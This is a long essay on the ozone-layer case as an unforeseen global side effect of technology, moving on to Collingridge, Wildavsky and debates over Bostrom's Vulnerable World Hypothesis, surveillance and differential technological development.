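Damage to the ozone layer is the best documented case of people changing the whole planet by accident. They also noticed the damage, stopped most of what was causing it, and can now measure the layer's recovery. The case therefore appeals both to people who think civilisations learn from their mistakes and to people who think ours has been lucky.

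### A chemical chosen for its safety

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, looked for a replacement and settled on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Midgley demonstrated the first two properties in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

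For forty years hardly anyone asked where CFCs went after they were released. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock took a very sensitive detector he had invented on a voyage to Antarctica and found CFCs in the air all the way there. In 1973, when nobody had yet identified a danger from CFCs, Lovelock and two colleagues wrote that the gases presented "no conceivable hazard".

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually break the molecules down. Rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight near the ground is too weak to split them. They drift for decades until they rise through the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. High in that layer, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom loose. In a paper of June 1974, Molina and Rowland proposed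 that the atom then does this:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

Together the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and a single oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom free to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. CFCs can reach the stratosphere because of the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen.

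Chemists were ready for this idea partly by chance. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle, and a dispute over supersonic airliners had led other researchers to study the stratosphere just before Molina and Rowland began their work.

### The hole that the models missed

The United States, Canada and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. Meanwhile, the forecasts became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that about 16 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 it lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 per cent.

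In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third each spring, from roughly 300 Dobson units to 200. A hundred units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. Scientists speak of a "hole" where the reading drops below 220 (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). No model had predicted such a fall. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged readings below 180 as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still deciding whether to believe them.

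Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the modellers had left out an important process. Their models covered reactions between gases but not reactions on solid surfaces. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds that do not harm ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that thin clouds form in it. The two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the Sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986.

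Governments acted before anyone had confirmed what caused the ozone hole. The first countries to sign the Montreal Protocol, on 16 September 1987, agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole that month to measure the chlorine. After the measurements linked the hole to CFCs, governments met in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 and agreed to phase the chemicals out.

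### How far the layer has recovered

The treaty's Ozone Secretariat counts 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances as phased out, but the gases already in the air take much longer to disappear. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since dropped by about a third, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue.

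A single season is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and reports that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

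### What the treaty prevented

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the planet had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Low ozone over the poles lasted all year instead of appearing only in spring. In the 2050s ozone also collapsed in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, because cooling there allowed the same cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over the poles. Sunburning radiation in the northern summer more than doubled.

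Paul Young and colleagues added the effect on plants in 2021. Ultraviolet light stunts many plants, so forests and soils in their simulation held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by 2100. That carbon stayed in the air and warmed the simulated planet by a further 0.5 to 1 degree. The CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, added about 1.7 degrees more.

Many people would have died of cancer or hunger, but it is hard to see how ultraviolet light would have killed everyone, since people can cover their skin, stay indoors at noon and breed hardier crops. The case shows that a useful product can damage the whole planet in a way its makers could not have guessed. It therefore supports the first two of the five premises, but not the third, that some such effects would kill everyone.

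In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky", since nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine would do in the stratosphere before 1974. If industry had built its refrigerants around bromine, a close chemical relative of chlorine, he expected that a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Bromine is far more destructive to ozone than chlorine, about 60 times as much per atom on later estimates, because the compounds that tie it up break apart easily in sunlight.

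The arithmetic of growth supports him. If use of a chemical doubles every six years, a version 60 times as potent does the same damage about six doublings, or 35 years, sooner. The Antarctic hole opened around 1980, so by this rough estimate a bromine hole would have opened around the middle of the century, before anyone took regular measurements there.

How lucky we were depends on how likely manufacturers were to choose bromine. It is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, and its compounds are heavier and usually less stable, so manufacturers had commercial reasons to prefer CFCs. Industry did use bromine compounds called halons, but mostly in fire extinguishers. Still, no one chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, and cheap chemicals are not generally any safer than expensive ones.

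### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily alter or abandon a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it.

| Year | What people knew about CFCs and ozone | How hard it was to change |
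| --- | --- | --- |
| 1930 | Nothing | Easy, since hardly anyone used them |
| 1974 | A mechanism on paper | Easy for spray cans, hard for refrigerators |
| 1987 | A hole, with its cause still in dispute | Hard, though substitutes were close |
| 2000 | The cause and the likely course of recovery | Largely done in rich countries, but nobody could take back the gas in the air |

The history of CFCs fits the dilemma only in part. Controlling production became easier between 1974 and 1987, because chemical companies found substitutes once they expected regulation. Removing the CFCs already released did become harder every year, because governments cannot recall a gas that stays in the atmosphere for fifty or a hundred years.

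Collingridge thought forecasts of social effects were too unreliable to base decisions on. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to correct, rather than try to forecast better. This is close to von Neumann's trust in small decisions, but Collingridge added the condition that each decision must stay reversible.

### The case against demanding foresight

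The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, from resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. He thought that modern societies had come to overrate anticipation, and that many people wanted "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm.

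His main argument against this was that people learn what is dangerous mostly by trying things, so a rule against trying things leaves them with less knowledge and fewer tools for the next surprise. The rule also rests on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. But if a regulator holds back a good drug for ten years, the patients it would have saved die, and nobody holds an inquiry to count them. Wildavsky also argued that wealth protects people against dangers nobody has identified, because a rich society has hospitals, sturdy buildings and spare money for emergencies. Money spent on preventing a danger that never comes reduces that general protection. Most things are also both safe and dangerous. A jogger, for example, is more likely to have a heart attack while running but less likely to have one over the whole week.

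The history of CFCs fits the case for trial and error. If a regulator in 1930 had demanded proof that CFCs would do no lasting harm, the chemistry needed to find the fault would not have been available. Either the regulator would have approved them anyway, or families would have gone on sleeping near refrigerators that contained toxic sulphur dioxide. The danger was later discovered because a rich society paid people to study the upper atmosphere, and because Lovelock had invented a suitable detector for other purposes.

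The repair has also proceeded by trial and error. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still damaged ozone, though less. Their replacements, HFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to reduce those as well. That agreement should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

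Another mistake is still doing harm. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators had assumed only 0.5 per cent would leak. The leaks turned out to be larger. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

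This kind of correction requires continued monitoring. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China and saw it stop within a couple of years. But the WMO has since warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations. Resilience therefore costs money even when no problem is apparent, which makes it more like anticipation than Wildavsky's contrast between the two suggests.

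He still thought people should anticipate and prevent dangers that are likely, well understood and open to a remedy that works. He objected to spending heavily against dangers that are merely possible. Extinction by an unforeseen side effect is the hardest case for his view, because that danger is merely possible until it happens.

### Whether smaller disasters can teach enough

The obvious objection to trial and error is that extinction allows no second try, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002. He added that we can't necessarily rely on the institutions and habits that grew out of managing lesser risks.

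The reply is right about an error that ends a civilisation, but civilisations usually make smaller errors first. The Antarctic ozone hole was one of these. It opened over an almost uninhabited continent and showed what chlorine could do to the ozone layer while there was still plenty of ozone over the rest of the world.

Whether such a warning is enough depends on how much worse things get before the response takes effect. Suppose a harm grows at a yearly rate *g* and goes on growing for *r* years after people first notice it. They survive if

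$$\frac{\text{lethal level}}{\text{level at which people notice}} > e^{gr}$$

Twenty-six years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the peak of chlorine over Antarctica. A harm growing by 7 per cent a year would become about six times as large in that time, so if the response took as long, the warning would have to come before the damage reached a sixth of the lethal level. An infection that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so even a ten-week response would have to begin before it reached a thousandth of the lethal level. Some dangers have no early stage in which to respond, and vacuum decay, if it is possible, would be fatal the first time it happened.

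Smaller disasters are also a poor guide to how often the largest ones happen. Two worlds could each have a disaster that kills more than 10,000 people about once every ten years, even if the frequency of disasters were inversely proportional to the number of deaths in one world and only to the square root of that number in the other.

| Disasters that kill more than | First world | Second world |
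| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 people | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| 1 million people | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| 8 billion people | Once in 8 million years | Once in 9,000 years |

The risk of extinction is nearly 900 times as high in the second world. Yet a historian with a hundred years of records might not be able to tell which world she lived in. The chance of a century without a disaster that kills a million people is 90 per cent in the first world and 37 per cent in the second. The example also makes her task easier by assuming that large disasters are simply bigger versions of small ones, whereas she could not have learned about ozone loss from a record of chemical spills.

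Small disasters can therefore teach people how a particular danger works, if the danger also occurs on a small scale and grows slowly enough. They teach much less about how likely extinction is, and nothing about a danger that works in a new way. Bostrom's reply still holds for dangers that are fast or new, but it doesn't justify giving up trial and error for other dangers.

### Whether civilisations become better at surviving

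Wildavsky might answer that a society learns more from disasters than the facts about each danger, and that living through many of them could make it better at coping in general. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, argues that this happens only under conditions that are rarely met.

The essay's main claim is that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, because those who spend on survival lose out to rivals who don't. Its example is a monster asleep in the Pacific that will wake in about 200 years and kill everyone. Everybody accepts the evidence, and humanity could stop the monster at a large but affordable cost. According to the essay, humanity would almost certainly fail, because the cost comes now and the benefit comes later. Any leader who pays will lose ground to leaders who put the money into growth or weapons.

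The essay allows one exception. If disasters are frequent and mild enough, groups that prepare for them will do better than groups that do not, and skill at surviving them will spread. Immune systems evolved this way, because infections are common and most animals survive them. But the disasters that could end a civilisation are rare and severe. The essay adds that even where the exception holds, skill at handling familiar dangers may not help against a new one.

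A simple model makes the condition more exact. Suppose that preparing costs a society a fraction *c* of its growth each year, that disaster strikes with yearly probability *q*, and that it destroys a fraction *L* of any society that has not prepared and nothing of one that has. The prepared society grows faster in the long run if

$$q \ln\frac{1}{1-L} > c$$

Let *c* be 0.5 per cent. If disaster strikes once in 50 years, preparing is worthwhile as long as the unprepared would lose more than 22 per cent. If it strikes once in 1,000 years, they would have to lose more than 99.3 per cent. In the model, preparing brings no advantage when a disaster affects the prepared and unprepared alike, as the monster does. Either the preparations work and save the freeloaders too, or they fail and everyone dies. Severity alone does not prevent the learning, because even a very severe disaster rewards preparation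 if it spares the prepared.

One objection in the comments on the essay was that countries had joined together to ban CFCs worldwide, even though the problem was distant and global. The ban is a counterexample to the claim that competition always defeats such efforts, but the ozone problem was much easier than the monster. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of some $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country had followed. A few large companies made most of the world's supply, and they expected to sell the substitutes. The case shows that countries can cooperate when it costs them little, but defeating the monster would require more than that.

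Another commenter observed that societies do not have to die for others to learn, because people copy what works from their neighbours and study the ruins of those who failed. This seems to be the weakest point in the essay's analogy with evolution, since the signatories of 1987 had learned of the danger from scientific papers, without a rival civilisation having to die of it. One reply was that very few people study past collapses, and that nobody seems to have heeded the warning of Easter Island. That reply disputes how often societies learn this way but concedes that they can.

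One reader also thought that a single source of frequent, survivable disasters would be enough to weed out the most short-sighted groups. That may be so, but a society can become very good at surviving floods without learning anything about the stratosphere. The essay's author, who had warned at the start that the full argument could easily be wrong, conceded that some of the objections might well be correct.

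The monster is also a danger that everybody has foreseen. If the essay is right about it, humanity will die out because it fails to coordinate, and better prediction would not help. With CFCs, by contrast, nobody knew of the danger for more than forty years, and governments acted within thirteen years of learning about it.

### Good surprises and bad ones

Some unforeseen effects are welcome. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 as a painkiller, and doctors learned much later that it helps prevent heart attacks. If unforeseen effects can be good or bad, it isn't obvious why the chance of them should count against a technology.

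For most purposes, ozone loss shouldn't weaken the case for trial and error. When people can withdraw products that turn out badly and keep those that turn out well, surprises are on balance a benefit, because only the good ones last. This is the best reason to think that Wildavsky was right about ordinary technology. The argument fails when a bad surprise cannot be reversed, because it then lasts as long as a good one, or longer.

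Surprises also affect survival asymmetrically, depending on how safe a civilisation already is. If natural causes are the only threat, with a yearly risk of one in 870,000, humanity has at least a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. A surprise could raise this chance by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, but could lower it to zero. For a civilisation this safe, nearly all surprises that could change its chance of survival would lower it.

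With a man-made risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is only 37 per cent. A good surprise could now add up to 63 percentage points, while a bad one could take away at most 37. The same reversal affects Jonas's rule about bad forecasts. The full gain is still harder to come by than the full loss, because an invention would have to remove every man-made danger at once to add all 63 points, whereas a single lethal side effect is enough to take away the 37.

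The chance of unforeseen effects should count heavily against technologies that spread by themselves and that nobody can recall, but very little against those that people can switch off. In 1930 nobody could have predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but a chemist could have predicted that a gas which nothing breaks down would build up and spread over the whole planet. That buildup and spread made the harm very hard to undo.

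## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics, since 2019

Trial and error works as long as people can give up an invention that turns out badly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions that would do their damage before people could give them up. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

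The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless they get far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, which has three relevant features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
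- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. In a world of 8 billion people, 15 per cent would mean 1.2 billion deaths and 6.8 billion survivors. That is more than twice the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know when people should accept drastic political changes, and most would accept a good deal to avoid losing a billion lives.

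Bostrom defines a separate existential version, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Evidence for the ordinary version only partly supports this one. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must pass Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three barriers by starting, becoming global and killing everyone. A catastrophe that just meets the 15 per cent threshold has passed only the first two.

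Bostrom leaves open whether even the ordinary version is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not doomed, because people might change the world order in time.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

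In this version of history, Szilard sees the danger at once. He cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. With Albert Einstein's help he convinces President Roosevelt, who bans research in nuclear physics. The students and professors who lose their jobs wonder why, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries, but these are everywhere. In the optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance and the threat of execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

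In this story, Szilard makes a correct forecast and the president believes it, but this does not prevent disaster, because the materials are too common and a few people will always want to use them. Better foresight could have helped only if someone had known before the discovery that this line of physics led to an easy bomb, but Szilard learned how easy it was by discovering how to make one.

### Four types of vulnerability

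"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. He describes three other types, which differ in why people cause the harm.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | Do those responsible foresee the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | Easy nukes | Yes, and they want it |
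| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use their destructive power | A nuclear first strike that would succeed | Yes |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and it adds up | Much worse global warming | They could |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people set it off by accident | An experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | No |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from destroying a city, which would mean at least 8,000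 people today. Sotos's model, in which many people each have a small yearly chance of ending civilisation, describes the same danger.

Bostrom illustrates Type-2a by changing some facts about the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could hit back after a surprise attack, mainly because its submarines were hard to find, and this gave both a reason not to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches almost impossible to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived more or less unharmed. Fear alone could then have started a war that neither wanted.

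For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines that the emissions that will warm the real planet by about 3 degrees would instead warm it by 15 or 20. No single driver or farmer could cause the disaster, but each would still save money by burning fuel. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half of humanity into an action that would devastate civilisation if that many people took it.

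A civilisation could accurately forecast any of these disasters decades ahead and still suffer it. The forecast would give people time to prepare, but it would not change the motives of the terrorist, the general or the driver.

### Type-0 and the one per cent chance

Type-0 is different because a good forecast would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Bostrom's first example is a world where a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, and where scientists could overlook this as easily as they overlooked the role of lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb. In that world, the Trinity test would have ended life on Earth in 1945.

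Bostrom then explains why this example is not quite right. Suppose that careful calculation had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that physicists needed another ten years to find out whether it was really zero. Humanity would have been much better off waiting, but the Americans might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If the air had then caught fire, the disaster would have been unintended, but rivalry would have been as much to blame as ignorance. He therefore says that this version fits Type-2a, with a harm that is not certain.

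Some invented figures show how much the rivalry matters. Say that the Americans saw a 30 per cent chance of a German test within the ten years. Waiting alone would have reduced the risk of ignition during that time from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, at the price of a 30 per cent chance that Hitler had the only bombs. If both sides had agreed to wait, they would have removed the whole risk for ten years and lost only time. The same forecast could therefore have led to opposite decisions, depending on whether the two sides could trust each other. (The fear may have been exaggerated. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have made him even less keen on the bomb.)

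To exclude such cases, Bostrom requires that the disaster come from bad luck and not from a coordination failure. The people in charge must have believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, so that they would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. They would have learned something new from an accurate forecast and had no reason to ignore it.

Pure cases of failed foresight are hard to find. Bostrom's cleaner example is a collider that unexpectedly produces dangerous strangelets, but he concedes in a note that national prestige affects how much physics governments pay for, and that those who allocate the money may value curiosity more than the public does. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a purer case, a planet with magnesium dust everywhere and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown until someone learns enough chemistry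 to start one that burns everything. CFCs may be the nearest real case. A perfectly coordinated world would have approved them in 1930, although the damage they did was far below Bostrom's threshold.

Type-0 also fits awkwardly into the hypothesis. Bostrom claims that devastation is extremely likely unless the world escapes its semi-anarchic condition, but by his definition a Type-0 disaster could strike a world that had escaped. Good governance would not reveal the flaw, though once somebody had discovered it, governance would help by stopping less careful people from going ahead anyway. Bostrom even allows that leaders with extensive surveillance powers might become more prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

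He gives no probability for a Type-0 disaster, but says the risk is usually negligible and is greater when a technology disturbs nature in a new way. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a defence of rapid progress, Tabarrok tries to set an upper limit on the risk using the historical record. There have been roughly 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers. If each had the same chance of being a black ball, that chance would have to be below about one in 300 million for a record with no black balls to be more likely than not. If there have been a billion inventions, including ideas that nobody patented or published, the limit falls to about one in 1.4 billion.

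Even at the lower figure, Tabarrok calculates that humanity would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving the year 2200 if the rate of invention keeps growing and reaches three billion a year by then. The limit is also weak because it assumes that inventions are not becoming more dangerous, which Tabarrok admits is suspect, and because it relies on a historical record that only survivors can observe.

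Anyone can invent a hidden danger, so we also need a way to decide which ones deserve attention. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends looking for rival hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is similar or greater before acting on any of them.

### Four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, police individuals so well that no one could carry out a destructive plan, or build a system of global governance that could make states cooperate.

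He rejects the first as a general solution, because stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe in itself. The second would do surprisingly little against Type-1 dangers. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so suppose that each power of ten between one attacker and a million is equally likely. That gives six equal ranges. Halving the number of people willing to attack moves it down by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of one range, and so prevents devastation in only

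$$\frac{0.30}{6} \approx 5\%$$

of cases. With three ranges instead of six, the figure is 10 per cent. Bostrom gives the same two percentages.

That leaves policing and governance. To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers check anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would do little about Type-2a vulnerabilities, where states are the danger, so the world would also need an authority able to stop them.

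Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says that his argument gives a reason for these measures, but that he has not weighed it against the reasons against them.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears. A surveillance system would take years to build, while the interval between a dangerous publication and its first use might be days. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The Cold War also gives him little confidence in last-minute cooperation. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited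 disarmament.

### Whether the remedy is worse

Tabarrok mainly objects that states have come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world state strong enough to watch everyone would have to crush dissent to stay in power. It would have reason to prevent economic growth, because new industries produce new rivals, and it would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. Tabarrok adds that an AI that monitored everyone on Earth and could call out armed officers would itself be a serious existential risk.

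A commenter on Tabarrok's essay replied that Bostrom analyses these measures and does not recommend them. Bostrom's claim was that if many people could each release a pathogen that killed billions, and vaccines and masks could not keep up, something like mass surveillance would be necessary. Tabarrok made the better point when he answered that even then it would not be sufficient, because a government able to prevent a pandemic might use its power for other things. Bostrom says that surveillance and effective global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but only a government that wants to prevent disasters will be effective at preventing them. Tabarrok notes that many states that could tax pollution subsidise fossil fuels instead.

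Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes universal surveillance look better than it would if judged by the risk of extinction. Suppose that devastation is certain without surveillance and impossible with it, and that one devastated civilisation in ten never recovers. Surveillance then lowers existential risk only if it has less than a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If devastation is possible but not certain, that chance must be even lower.

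Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the politics of the proposal. They were responding to Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, who wanted governments to treat man-made dangers to human survival as security matters, protecting humankind as national security protects the nation. Hobson and Corry distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might make future harm possible. Security policy allows exceptional measures against threats. Extending those measures to risks would leave them with no obvious limit, since almost anything could contribute to some future harm. Hobson and Corry see Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where this leads. They also ask who would decide what humanity needs, and fear that a powerful few would pursue their own interests in its name.

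Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the danger. But somebody has to estimate the danger, and Bostrom gives no probability for the hypothesis. He also says that one dominant superpower could, in theory, impose the solution on everyone else, and that this would be satisfactory as far as the hypothesis is concerned. Hobson and Corry therefore have good grounds for their fear, although it has no bearing on whether the urn contains a black ball.

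Ćirković has a different worry about surveillance, which he names after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule produces people like her, a surveillance state could enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was built to control. Ćirković recommends working against totalitarianism instead. Bostrom's arithmetic weakens both the worry and the recommendation, because if halving the number of potential attackers prevents devastation in only 5 per cent of cases, doubling it should cause devastation in only about 5 per cent more.

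### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom also defends differential technological development, a milder policy he first proposed in 2002. Under this policy, people would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Even if people will eventually invent everything possible, it matters whether the vaccine comes before the pathogen. He advises scientists to avoid work on laser isotope separation, which could make enriching uranium cheaper, and to work on detecting disease outbreaks. He answers the objection that someone else will make the discovery anyway by arguing that even a month's delay could be valuable if every month without a defence is dangerous.

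*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counters this with von Neumann's doubt that anyone can stop only the harmful parts of technology. His doubt is a stronger objection to a ban than to a delay, because a delay has to last only until the defence is ready. He thought military secrets could be kept for only about five years, but even that could be long enough to develop a vaccine.

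Tabarrok argues that restricting laser enrichment may hold back the safest users most, because companies that want it for power stations will obey and North Korea will not. He would rather speed up all technological development. If every danger has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing faster shortens the time people face the danger without the antidote.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that a danger and its antidote each have a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and that once the danger is here it has a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe until the antidote arrives. If these rates are μ for the antidote, λ for the danger and *h* for the catastrophe, the chance of survival is

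$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\times\frac{\mu}{\mu+h}$$

The first term is the chance that the antidote comes first. The second is the chance that the danger comes first but the antidote still arrives in time. For a Type-0 danger that strikes as soon as people discover it, the second term is zero.

| Pace of invention | Survival if the danger takes time to do harm | Survival if it strikes at once |
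| --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 75% | 50% |
| Everything twice as fast | 83% | 50% |
| Only the antidote twice as fast | 89% | 67% |

Tabarrok is right that general acceleration can help against dangers that leave time to respond. It does not help against dangers that strike immediately, and speeding up only the antidote is better in both cases. The model also overstates the benefit of acceleration because it treats an antidote as effective as soon as somebody invents it. As another comment on the essay pointed out, a weapon may need to work only once in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time, and faster research does not necessarily mean faster distribution.

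### Looking into the urn

To develop technologies in a better order, people need some idea of which ones are dangerous. In the simple urn, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, so Bostrom adds textures that give a clue. Ćirković thinks Bostrom should have gone much further. He argues that if people can learn where the black balls are, they should do that first and leave them in the urn, instead of drawing at random and trying to police the results.

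Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, showing what each invention requires and what it leads to. Part of the method already exists as exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics would allow future engineers to build. Researchers would mark the dangers on each branch and combine different forecasting methods to rank them. To the objection that technology is too complicated, he replies that a good mechanic can tell which of a car's thousands of parts has failed, even when the owner has no idea, because the mechanic roughly understands how the groups of parts work together.

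But the mechanic has seen many cars break down, and nobody has seen another civilisation fail. Ćirković also points out that experts have often been wrong to call something impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought we would never know what stars are made of, and the aviation pioneer Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković uses these mistakes to encourage anyone who thinks the map is impossible, but they also show that well-informed people have predicted technology badly.

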